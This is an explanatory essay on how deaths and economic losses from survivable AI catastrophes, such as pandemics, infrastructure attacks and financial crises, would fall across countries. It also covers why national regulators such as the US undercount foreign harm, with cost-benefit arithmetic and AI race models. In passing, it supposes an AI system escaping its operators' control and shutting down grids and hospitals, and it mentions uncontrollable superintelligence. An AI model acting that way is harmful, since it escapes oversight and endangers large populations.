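# How the harms of survivable AI catastrophes would fall across countries

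## What is a survivable AI catastrophe, and why would a national regulator undercount it?

A survivable AI catastrophe is a disaster that artificial intelligence causes or makes possible, and that kills or impoverishes people on a very large scale but leaves humanity alive and able to recover. Examples would be an engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people or a cyberattack that cut off electricity in several countries for months. The governments best placed to prevent such disasters are those of the developer states, the countries that host and can regulate the companies building the most capable AI. These are currently mainly the United States and China. Most of the world's people live in neither country, so a government that considers only its own people's potential losses will leave out most of the people who could be harmed.

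### From a million deaths to extinction

A survivable catastrophe is one that does not destroy humanity's long-term potential. Philosophers call a catastrophe that does destroy it existential. Extinction is existential, but so are some outcomes with billions of survivors, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a collapse is not existential if humanity ever recovers from it, even many millennia later. People living through a collapse might have no way to tell whether it was existential.

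Researchers agree much less on how bad a disaster must be to count as a catastrophe at all. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the word for risks that affect about 10 percent of the world's population across many regions but still allow recovery. Ten percent is roughly 800 million people, but "affect" is a loose term, since their examples include both the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, and mass unemployment. Shulman and Thornley reserve "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, use a far lower threshold of more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They contrast this with the 800 million deaths required by an earlier forecasting tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According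 to the essay *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, the XPT defined extinction as a human population below 5,000.

The highest death toll on this list is five thousand times the lowest. Whether COVID-19 qualifies depends on which threshold is used. It killed more than 1.2 million people in the United States alone, by the count Shulman and Thornley cite, which exceeds the lowest threshold but is far below 5 billion. The lower part of the range matters most for working out which countries suffer, because a disaster that kills ten million people could spare nearly every country, while one that kills five of every nine people on Earth cannot spare many.

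Three kinds of disaster have enough history to show where the harm might fall. The first is a pandemic. Someone with AI assistance could design a pathogen that spreads faster or kills more often than natural ones, a task that once took a team of experts. The second is an attack on infrastructure, in which AI-written malware, or an AI system that its operators no longer control, shuts down power grids, hospitals or communications. The third is a financial crisis, which could begin with an attack on banks and payment systems, or with unintended losses cascading as many AI trading systems react to one another.

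### What stops at the border

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A factory that pollutes a river profits from its production, while people downstream bear some of the harm. Similarly, an AI company that releases a risky model collects the revenue but bears only a small fraction of the expected damage.

Regulation is the usual remedy. A government can force the company to take other people's losses seriously by making it pay for the harm or by forbidding the release. But regulation normally covers only the harms that the government cares about. If a regulator counts harm to its citizens and ignores harm to foreigners, the foreign harm remains an externality for both the company and the regulator.

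In the United States, this is official practice under Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to how federal agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation. The 2003 version directs agencies to focus on "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents of the United States" (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). Agencies report effects abroad separately. In 2023, the budget office adopted a replacement that, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, allowed agencies to include effects on noncitizens living abroad in some cases. The government rescinded it in January 2025 and went back to the 2003 text, so the default is again to focus on domestic effects. Agencies have departed from that default before. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included harm to foreigners in its estimate of the damage from carbon emissions.

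Suppose a developer state has 5 percent of the world's population, and an AI disaster kills 100 million people worldwide. The state's domestic share is the portion of the harm that falls inside its borders. Its exposure ratio is its loss per person divided by the world average.

| How the country fares | Deaths at home | Domestic share | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than average | 1 million | 1% | 0.2 |
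| Same as everyone else | 5 million | 5% | 1 |
| Worse than average | 20 million | 20% | 4 |

Suppose a safety rule would cut the probability of this disaster by one percentage point. The rule would save a million lives worldwide in expectation, regardless of how the country fares. A regulator who counts only people at home would count 10,000 lives saved if the country is well sheltered, 50,000 if harm falls evenly, and 200,000 if the country is badly exposed. The national-global gap is the difference between the caution that serves one country's interest and the caution that serves the world's. In this example, the gap exists in all three cases but is much wider when the country is sheltered.

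Extinction corresponds to the middle row, with far larger numbers. Counted in lives, every country's exposure ratio is exactly 1. Shulman and Thornley also assume that everyone on Earth is equally likely to die in their 5-billion-death catastrophe. That simplification is reasonable for a disaster of that size, but it is the assumption most likely to fail for smaller ones.

The same problem can also be described by treating safety as a public good, which benefits everyone, whoever pays for it, and so tempts each party to let others pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) asks whether that idea helps explain the challenges of advanced AI, and looks for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health. In the example above, the country pays the whole cost of the safety rule, but 80 to 99 percent of the lives the rule saves are foreign.

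### Why lives and dollars give different maps

To compare a safety rule's benefits with its costs, regulators need both in the same unit. They usually convert lives saved into money using the value of a statistical life, the sum a government uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $14.2 million. Economists estimate what people would pay by asking them or by studying their choices, such as how much extra pay they require to take dangerous work.

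The $14.2 million figure comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which gives it for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the increase reflects adjustments for prices and real incomes.

Suppose the safety rule costs the country $500 billion. If harm falls evenly, the 50,000 lives saved at home are worth $710 billion and the rule passes. If the country is sheltered, the 10,000 lives saved at home are worth $142 billion and the rule fails, although the disaster's worldwide toll is the same. Worldwide, the rule is worth $14.2 trillion if every life is valued at the American price. Even if each foreign life is valued at a tenth of that price, the total is about $1.5 trillion, three times the cost.

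The value of a statistical life is usually set lower in poorer countries, because people with less money can pay less to avoid a risk. Measuring a disaster's harm in dollars can therefore greatly change each country's share of it. If a pandemic killed 100,000 people in the United States and a million in a poorer country where the official value is one tenth as high, the United States would account for 9 percent of the deaths but half of their total dollar value. Including lost property and output also raises rich countries' share, since they have more of both to lose. A ranking by dollars can also hide the places where a given loss does the most damage, since a $100 billion loss is well under 1 percent of a year's output in the United States but more than the entire annual output of many low-income countries.

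Counting lives captures what most people fear about a pandemic but misses most of the harm of a financial crisis. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, observe that most economic work on catastrophes instead treats them as a fall in consumption and leaves out mass death. They show how to express a large loss of life as an equivalent fall in wealth or consumption, and find that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10 percent or more of annual consumption. This conversion uses the value of a statistical life, which comes from choices about small risks, and *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* cautions that people would pay much more than it implies to escape certain or highly probable death. The value works tolerably for a rule that slightly reduces everyone's risk, but multiplying it by the number of dead to get "the cost of extinction" is much harder to defend.

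### What experts expect, and who they think is exposed

The most detailed recent estimates of how likely such disasters are come from a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revised. The study recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and experts rated severity only in areas where they claimed expertise. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

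The panel put the probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent, and from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 percent, if companies and governments carry on as they are. With "pragmatic" safety efforts, both estimates fall to 12 percent. The two categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon could belong in either, so adding the probabilities would count some catastrophes twice.

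These numbers are high partly because the threshold is low. At the American value of a statistical life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, while a million deaths is equivalent to $14.2 trillion. A disaster can therefore meet the financial threshold with far less harm than it would need to meet the death threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale's markers may not be equivalent across types of harm. The top level also has no upper limit, and includes threats to humanity's existence. But forecasting tournaments that used the 800-million-death threshold produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, which suggests that most of the probability in the Delphi study is for disasters that would kill far fewer people. The comparison is rough, because the forecasters were different people, and specialists in a risk tend to give higher probabilities of extreme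 outcomes than practised forecasters do.

The panel also rated how vulnerable different groups are to the risks and how responsible they are for addressing them. The experts rated users of AI and "affected stakeholders", meaning members of the public and others affected by AI decisions, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the risks. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but considered the developers only moderately to highly vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the groups most responsible for addressing the risks are not the most vulnerable to them, and that this weakens the incentive to act.

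This finding covers seven kinds of actor and, in a separate set of ratings, 14 economic sectors, but it does not rank countries. The study classes shopkeepers in Lagos and San Francisco as affected stakeholders and does not distinguish between them. The panel was also not well placed to compare countries, because 79 percent of its members came from North America or Europe and two people came from Africa.

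The difference between countries matters because of how societies usually protect people from dangers that others are responsible for preventing. Saeri and colleagues point out that passengers and patients also bear dangers that engineers, manufacturers and regulators must prevent. Societies manage this split with mandatory standards and liability. These work best when the people at risk can vote out the government or sue the manufacturer that failed them, but someone killed abroad because of a developer state's lax rules had no vote in that state.

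Extinction would kill the developer state's own people along with everyone else. Its regulator would still undercount the loss by leaving out foreigners, but could not expect its own country to escape, as it might in a survivable catastrophe. If the country that builds the AI also has better hospitals, stronger cyber defences and more public money than others, its regulator may count an even smaller share of the world's loss than the country's share of the world's population. The claim to be tested is therefore that uneven harm widens the gap between the national and global loss more than extinction does.

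## How much of an extinction would one government count as its own loss?

If humanity went extinct, the United States would lose all of its roughly 330 million people. They are about 4 percent of the world's population, so a government that counted only American lives would count about 4 percent of the loss. People easily confuse these two facts. They will conclude that the American government already has every reason it could need to prevent extinction if they are thinking of the 330 million, or that it will do far too little if they are thinking of the 4 percent.

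Governments mostly decide whether a small reduction in risk is worth its price, and a country's share of the world's population matters to that decision. A measure that lowered the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 8.2 million lives in expectation, about 330,000 of them American. An expensive measure may therefore be worth the price to the world but not to the United States. China, with about 17 percent of the world's people, would count a larger part of the benefit as its own.

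### Waiting for someone else to pay

A low risk of extinction is a global public good, so each country is tempted to let others pay for it. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, made this argument in a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction*. He says governments may leave it to others to provide safer laboratories and stronger controls on the most capable AI, for example. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with identifying a second difficulty, which is that most of the people who would benefit from a lower risk have not been born.

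Rivalry makes the problem worse. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a state may hesitate to spend on AI safety if it fears that a competitor will put the same money into offensive capabilities. Both would be better off if both spent on safety, but neither wants to be the only one to do so.

How much countries neglect a public good depends on what it takes to supply it. The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods on this basis. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, applied his scheme to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and Blomquist and colleagues use several of the same categories. The table combines the two accounts but leaves out Barrett's fifth category, in which countries need only agree on a common standard.

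| What the supply depends on | Example outside AI | Counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| The single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | A technical breakthrough in controlling AI |
| The weakest effort | Eradicating a disease | Basic safeguards wherever people build or use AI |
| Everyone's total effort | Limiting climate change | Shared standards for safety assessments |
| Everyone holding back | Not using nuclear weapons | Not racing to build superintelligence |

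A large country has so much to lose from an asteroid impact that it might pay for the whole defence itself, even though other countries would get most of the benefit. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could do the same for AI safety. There is less hope of this in a race, because stopping gives a country little protection if its rival carries on.

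So a 4 percent share does not by itself lead a government to neglect prevention. If the total loss is large enough and prevention is cheap enough, 4 percent of the benefit can exceed the full cost.

### When 4 percent is enough

Shulman and Thornley calculate that a package of American spending against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would be worth its cost to the United States, even counting only the American lives it would save.

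Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035. If everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one. Shulman and Thornley judge that their proposed package of preventive measures would lower the probability of a catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by five ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, this comes to 181,500 American lives saved in expectation.

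They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation gave for 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year, the highest rate that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use, reduces the benefit to $646 billion. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test.

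Most of these choices work against their conclusion. If they instead use the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The least certain number is the risk reduction, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This claim is fairly modest by their own estimates. They put the total risk over the decade at about 1.85 percent, so the package would need to remove only about a twentieth of it. Even a reduction of 0.062 percentage points would be enough to cover the $400 billion.

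Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion of spending, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. More than 90 percent is for biological threats, including a network to monitor American waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Their result therefore strongly supports pandemic defence, but is weaker evidence about how much caution over AI would serve American interests. The loss from slowing or restricting AI development would mainly be the benefits that people gave up, which the $400 billion does not include.

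The calculation also assumes that Americans face the same risk of death as everyone else, which is certain only in an extinction. An event that kills 5 billion people could leave more than 3 billion alive, and the survivors might live mostly in a few countries. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cause a famine killing 5.5 billion people. Americans might face a higher risk than average in that war, because they would be targets. If they faced a lower risk, as they might in a pandemic, the $646 billion benefit would shrink in proportion. In an extinction, the 5 in 9 chance of death becomes a certainty, so the expected saving rises to 330,000 American lives and the discounted benefit to about $1.2 trillion.

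Passing this test still leaves a gap between what is worth funding for one country and what is worth funding for the world. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that achieves the same 0.1-point reduction for $1 trillion. That is more than the reduction is worth to the United States alone, but a coalition of countries could split the cost so that each gained more than it spent. If each foreign life is valued at a tenth of the American figure, the worldwide benefit of the reduction is about $2.4 trillion. Any measure that achieves it for between $646 billion and $2.4 trillion would then be worth funding for the world, but not for the United States if it paid alone.

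The argument also works only for very large countries. Australia has about 28 million people, a third of one percent of the world's population. On the same assumptions and at the same American value per life, the package would save about 15,400 Australians in expectation, a benefit worth $55 billion after discounting. An Australian has as much reason as an American to want a lower risk, but far fewer Australians would share the cost. China would pass the test if it valued a life at about $1 million or more.

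Leigh's argument for spending applies to a country of any size. He cites the economist Charles Jones, who finds in some versions of his model that spending 1 percent of output each year on reducing AI's existential risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. In Jones's main version for purely selfish people, the figure is over 8 percent. Leigh notes that countries gave up around 4 percent of output to limit deaths from COVID-19. But a small country that is willing to spend the money still needs an effective way to reduce the risk. Australia is not a leading AI developer, so its government cannot make the decisions that would reduce the risk most and has to persuade the governments that can.

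### People who are not yet born

The count so far includes only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and no government counts those lost generations as its own loss. Leigh observes that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages, so they depend entirely on how much the living care about them.

To show why extinction differs from other disasters, he writes social welfare as a sum over all future time. Each moment's wellbeing is multiplied by a survival term, which equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A depression or a war lowers wellbeing for some years before it recovers, whereas extinction reduces the survival term, and therefore every later entry in the sum, to 0.

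How much the loss of future generations matters depends on a dispute in ethics. The total view, as the philosopher Derek Parfit called it, holds that additional happy lives make the world better, so preventing them is a loss. Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and that people who never exist are not harmed. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional worthwhile lives have no value at all. If they count fully, and a trillion people would otherwise have lived, Americans alive today make up about 0.03 percent of the loss, compared with 4 percent if only people alive today count.

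Even if a government tried to include this loss, discounting would remove most of it from the count. Leigh points out that at 5 percent a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives 500 years from now. At the 7 percent rate that Shulman and Thornley use, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives about 340 years from now.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. They argue that a government which treated the loss of those generations as overwhelming would have to demand huge sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this. They prefer to base their case on people who can vote. About 80 percent of the years of American life that the package would save belong to people who are already alive. Those years are worth $517 billion, which is still more than the package would cost.

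A pandemic that killed 50 million people, almost all outside the developer state, would still leave humanity with a future. If future people count in full, a government that overlooked all of those deaths would miss far less than one that overlooked the future generations lost in an extinction. Whether uneven harm or extinction does more to widen the gap between the total harm and the harm a government counts is an open question mainly when the comparison is limited to people now living.

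### Why race models give everyone the same disaster

Shulman and Thornley treat the United States as deciding alone. In practice, developer states also watch each other, and researchers have built mathematical models of how rivals behave when rushing raises the risk of disaster. In most of these models, the disaster is equally bad for every competitor.

Later models follow *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between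 teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, every team chooses full safety. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

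This result depends heavily on the value of a disaster being 0. Suppose instead that the disaster is survivable and each team is protected well enough to keep 0.4 of the value of success. The loss to a team from cutting safety is now only 0.6*ε*/*n*. Because the teams are better protected, they take more risk, so safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. The calculation leaves out everyone outside the race, so the answer is the same whether the disaster would kill a thousand bystanders or a billion.

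Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) note in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that their model could also describe a disaster from which society recovers, such as severe damage to critical infrastructure. The disaster would still have to affect all the firms equally, which they say might happen if governments responded by banning the technology completely. Such a ban could equalise AI companies' losses, but not the number of deaths in each country.

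Modellers have good reasons to assume a common disaster. Many are thinking about a superintelligence that nobody can control. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this a "public cost" because it threatens a developer and its rival alike. Modellers are also usually asking whether competitors would hold back, which depends on what the competitors have to lose. They leave out bystanders, who have no such choice to make.

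Even with this shared assumption, modellers disagree about whether a common disaster restrains anyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not restrain countries already in a race, because each suffers the catastrophe whether its own AI or its rival's fails. Waiting offers no protection, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision. Roussel and colleagues find instead that both states do best by pausing once the harm from losing control is large enough compared with the prize. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, compare steady racing with restraint for two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Tan attributes a similar disagreement with earlier work to timing, since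 those researchers modelled a choice made before the race began, whereas his players assume that the rival is already accelerating.

None of these models includes the people who would be harmed without taking part. Tan comes closest, noting that each of two players counts its own loss, *D*, while society loses 2*D*. The multiple is larger when the rest of the world is included, because an extinction would kill about 25 times as many people worldwide as in the United States and about 6 times as many as in China. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster affects the two firms only by ending their profits, and they remark that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about losses to society. *To regulate or not* (2019) does not assume a common disaster, since only participants who ignore safety risk a setback, but that setback is also a private loss to a competitor. In all of these models,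 a disaster that devastated a third country and spared the racers would give them no reason to slow down.

### Whether a government believes it

If the American lives saved are enough to justify the cost of the package that Shulman and Thornley describe, the United States' small share of the loss from extinction cannot explain why it has not already funded the package. This may be partly because governments do not find extinction credible enough to act on.

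Leigh gives several reasons why they might not. Officials can estimate the risk of house fires from long records, but no such record exists for human extinction, so the official estimate may be far below the true risk. Ministers get little credit for preventing a disaster, because nothing happens. Individual voters also gain almost nothing from studying a danger they cannot affect. He concludes that politics leans "toward preventing modest disasters rather than avoiding Armageddon".

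History partly supports this. Blomquist and colleagues recount how the Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to safety improvements in the United States, which eventually contributed to international standards. But governments do not always learn from disasters they can picture. Leigh lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warnings that came before COVID-19, yet many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020. One possible reason is that Three Mile Island happened at home, while SARS, MERS and Ebola did most of their damage elsewhere. Tan is more pessimistic about AI and expects smaller disasters to leave the race intact because the prize for winning would be as large as before.

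An official who doubts that anything will ever kill 5 billion people could still support the pandemic measures that Shulman and Thornley propose. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual probability of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the measures to cost. No AI disaster on the scale of COVID-19 has happened yet, so there is no equally familiar example to cite for AI.

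Belief in the risk may be growing. Roussel and colleagues argue that states respond to the cost they perceive, and cite polls and expert statements as signs that concern about AI is rising. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable AI, and that the leaders of several rival companies supported him.

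A government's disbelief in a risk could still matter more than how unevenly the harm would fall. If American officials treated extinction as a tenth as likely as it really is, they would count 0.4 percent of the expected deaths worldwide instead of 4 percent. If they fully believed in the risk of a pandemic that would kill Americans at a fifth of the world's average rate, they would count 0.8 percent of the pandemic's expected deaths, twice the share they would count for extinction.

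## When does uneven harm widen the gap, and when does it narrow it?

A government that counts only its own people will accept too much risk from AI if its country gets a larger share of the gains than of the harm. Uneven harm can widen or narrow that gap, depending on how much of it falls inside the country.

### Share of the gains, share of the harm

If a project, such as releasing a more capable AI system, would bring the world gains worth *G* but has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that costs *L*, its expected loss is *pL*. The project is worth the risk to the world as long as *pL* is less than *G*, so the world's tolerated risk is *G*/*L*.

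A country that receives a share *a* of the gains and suffers a share *h* of the harm can make the same comparison with its own figures. Its gain is *aG* and its potential loss is *hL*, so its tolerated risk is *aG*/*hL*. Dividing this by the world's tolerated risk cancels *G* and *L*:

country's tolerated risk ÷ world's tolerated risk = *a* ÷ *h*

Suppose the project is worth $1 trillion to the world and the disaster would cost $100 trillion. The world should accept a risk of up to 1 percent. A country that gets 40 percent of the gains and 4 percent of the harm would gain $400 billion from the project and lose $4 trillion in the disaster, so it would accept a risk of up to 10 percent. If the actual risk were 5 percent, the country would expect to gain $200 billion on balance, while the world as a whole would expect to lose $4 trillion.

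A ratio of 1 means the country's interest matches the world's. Above 1, the country will allow some projects that are bad for the world, and below 1, it will forbid some that are good for the world.

The model is deliberately simple. It treats the decision as a single yes or no by one government, with no rival that would build the system anyway. It assumes that a loss ten times larger is exactly ten times worse, although many people would pay more than ten times as much to avoid the larger one. Using it requires measuring deaths and money in the same unit, so someone has to choose a price for a life. It counts harm in the country that ultimately suffers it, so American jobs lost because of a disaster abroad count toward the American share.

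The model also assumes that the project's gains arrive even if disaster follows. If a disaster would wipe out the gains, the formula gives the odds of disaster a country would tolerate rather than the probability, and the country in the example would tolerate a risk of 9.1 percent instead of 10. The difference is negligible for small risks.

### One country's shelter is another's exposure

Countries' shares of a disaster's deaths add up to 100 percent. Each country's share is its fraction of the world's population, *w*, multiplied by its exposure ratio, *e*. The population-weighted average of all countries' exposure ratios is therefore always 1, so if some countries have a death rate below the world average, others must have one above it.

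Unevenness therefore cannot widen the gap for every country at once. Replacing *h* with *we* in the formula gives a ratio of *a*/(*we*), which rises when a country's exposure falls. Suppose the United States, with 4 percent of the world's people, would get 40 percent of the gains from a project. In an extinction, its exposure ratio is 1, and it tolerates 10 times as much risk as the world should. That multiple rises to 40 if Americans die at a quarter of the average rate and falls to 2.5 if they die at four times the average rate.

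The gap closes at an exposure ratio of 10, where the United States suffers 40 percent of the deaths and gets 40 percent of the gains. At higher ratios, the United States would tolerate less risk than the world should. If every death were American, the exposure ratio would be 25, and the United States would tolerate only 0.4 times as much.

When a country with a small share of the world's population escapes most of the harm, the average harm elsewhere rises only slightly. If Americans die at a quarter of the average rate, the exposure ratio for everyone else rises only to 1.03, because the deaths that the United States avoids are spread over the other 96 percent of humanity. If China had the same protection instead, the average for the rest of the world would rise to 1.15. A developer state can therefore be well sheltered without any other country being much worse off than in an evenly spread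 disaster of the same size.

Uneven harm can narrow the gap for countries that gain little from AI. In an extinction, a country with 4 percent of the world's people but 1 percent of the gains has a ratio of gains share to deaths share of 0.25, so it wants much more caution than is best for the world. If it were sheltered enough to suffer only 1 percent of the deaths, its interest would match the world's exactly, but such a country has no AI company to regulate.

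When countries decide together, their shares of the gains and deaths add up. If China would get 30 percent of the gains, its ratio in an extinction would be about 1.8, compared with 10 for the United States. Together, the two would get 70 percent of the gains and suffer 21 percent of the deaths, for a ratio of 3.3. A joint decision would be much stricter than one by the United States alone but laxer than one by China alone. It would still leave out the 79 percent of people at risk who live elsewhere.

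### The American gap in lives and in dollars

A country's share of the harm from a disaster can vary greatly depending on what one counts. The United States produces about 26 percent of the world's output, so in an extinction it would account for that share of the lost income but only 4 percent of the deaths.

The table still assumes that Americans get 40 percent of the gains. In the pandemic, Americans die at a quarter of the average rate. Where the pandemic's harm is given in dollars, the value of a life in each country is assumed to be proportional to that country's average income. The payments attack is a cyberattack on payment systems that causes about 31 percent of its worldwide loss in the United States.

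| Disaster | Unit | American share of the harm | American exposure ratio | American tolerated risk compared with the world's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Lives | 4% | 1 | 10 times |
| Pandemic | Lives | 1% | 0.25 | 40 times |
| Extinction | Dollars | 26% | 6.5 | 1.5 times |
| Pandemic | Dollars | 8% | 2 | 5 times |
| Payments attack | Dollars | 31% | 7.8 | 1.3 times |

Only rows in the same unit are comparable, because changing the unit changes the ratio even when the disaster is the same. The ratio for extinction is 10 in lives but 1.5 in dollars. The thirtyfold difference between the pandemic in lives (40) and the payments attack in dollars (1.3) therefore partly reflects the change of unit. Within each unit, the pandemic widens the gap compared with extinction, by a factor of 4 in lives and 3.3 in dollars. The payments attack narrows it slightly.

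The gap is wider than in an extinction when the American exposure ratio is below 1 for harm measured in lives, or below 6.5 for harm measured in dollars. The dollar threshold is higher because an extinction would cost the average American 6.5 times as much income as it would cost the average person worldwide. In the dollar version of the pandemic, Americans lose twice as much per person as the world average. That ratio of 2 is below 6.5, so the gap is wider than in an extinction.

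Both units have flaws. Counting lives equally means that an American regulator and a world planner give every death the same value, although no government values foreign deaths as much as domestic ones. Counting dollars makes the national and global interests look closer than they are because it gives little weight to poor countries' losses.

The 40 percent figure is an assumption. If the true figure were 20 percent, every number in the last column would halve, but the pandemic would still widen the gap by the same factor. In dollars, though, the United States would then be slightly more cautious about extinction than would be best for the world, with a ratio of 0.8. So whether a gap exists can depend on who profits from AI as well as who is in danger.

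### The $646 billion calculation with unequal risk

A country's exposure also affects whether prevention is worth its cost to that country. The $646 billion benefit that Shulman and Thornley calculate for their preventive measures assumes that Americans run the same risk as everyone else. If the risk is unequal, the benefit is $646 billion multiplied by the American exposure ratio.

If the package costs $400 billion, American lives alone justify the spending only when the exposure ratio is at least about 0.62. To meet that threshold, a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would have to kill at least 114 million Americans, about a third of the population. If the package costs only the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, the threshold is about 0.5.

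Their conclusion holds up much better under the assumptions they consider realistic. If the package lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points rather than 0.1, it passes until the exposure ratio drops below about 0.12, which corresponds to 23 million American deaths. With the higher value of a statistical life and the 3 percent discount rate as well, the threshold falls to 0.05. At an exposure ratio of 0.25, as in the pandemic above, the decision depends on the size of the risk reduction, because the package is worth $161 billion if it cuts the risk by 0.1 points and $807 billion if it cuts the risk by 0.5 points.

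Unequal risk also changes the personal stakes. Shulman and Thornley estimate that an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a global catastrophe over the next decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. If Americans were only a quarter as exposed as the average person, their risk would still be more than twice the risk from cars. The package would also lower the risk of disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people, a benefit Shulman and Thornley don't count in the $646 billion.

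A model of climate disasters likewise ties what a region would pay for prevention to what it would lose. In *Environmental catastrophes and mitigation policies in a multiregion world*, Besley and Dixit divide the world into the United States, China, Europe and everywhere else, and assume that a catastrophe would cost each region two years of its output. They base this figure loosely on Hurricane Katrina, which they estimate cost New Orleans about one and a half years of the city's output, not counting the 1,836 deaths. In the model, each region would pay about 3.3 percent of its output every year for a worldwide policy that slowed the growth of emissions from 3 percent a year to 2.1 percent.

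In the next case, the losses are uneven, and a catastrophe costs the United States and Europe one year of output and China and everywhere else three. The United States and Europe would now pay only about 1.7 percent of output to avoid it, while the other regions would pay around 5 percent. Given the regions' sizes, the worldwide loss is about 15 percent larger than before, but American willingness to pay has halved.

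Acting alone makes an even bigger difference in their model, because cutting one country's emissions does little to lower a risk that depends on everyone's. With equal losses, the United States or China would pay only 0.4 percent of its output for a cut that no other region joined, an eighth of what it would pay for a worldwide cut.

### How severity limits unevenness

The larger a disaster, the less any country's death rate can exceed the world average. If a disaster kills a fraction *d* of humanity, no country's exposure ratio can exceed 1/*d*, because no country can lose more than all of its people. In a catastrophe that kills 5 of every 9 people, the highest possible ratio is 1.8, which the United States would reach only if every American died.

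A country with a share *w* of the world's population could escape every death as long as the share of humanity killed, *d*, did not exceed the share living elsewhere, 1 − *w*. That limit is 96 percent of humanity for the United States and 83 percent for China.

| Share of humanity killed | Deaths | Highest possible exposure ratio | Lowest possible for the United States | Lowest possible for China |
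|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 820 million | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 56% | 4.6 billion | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 7.4 billion | 1.1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 98% | 8.0 billion | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 8.2 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

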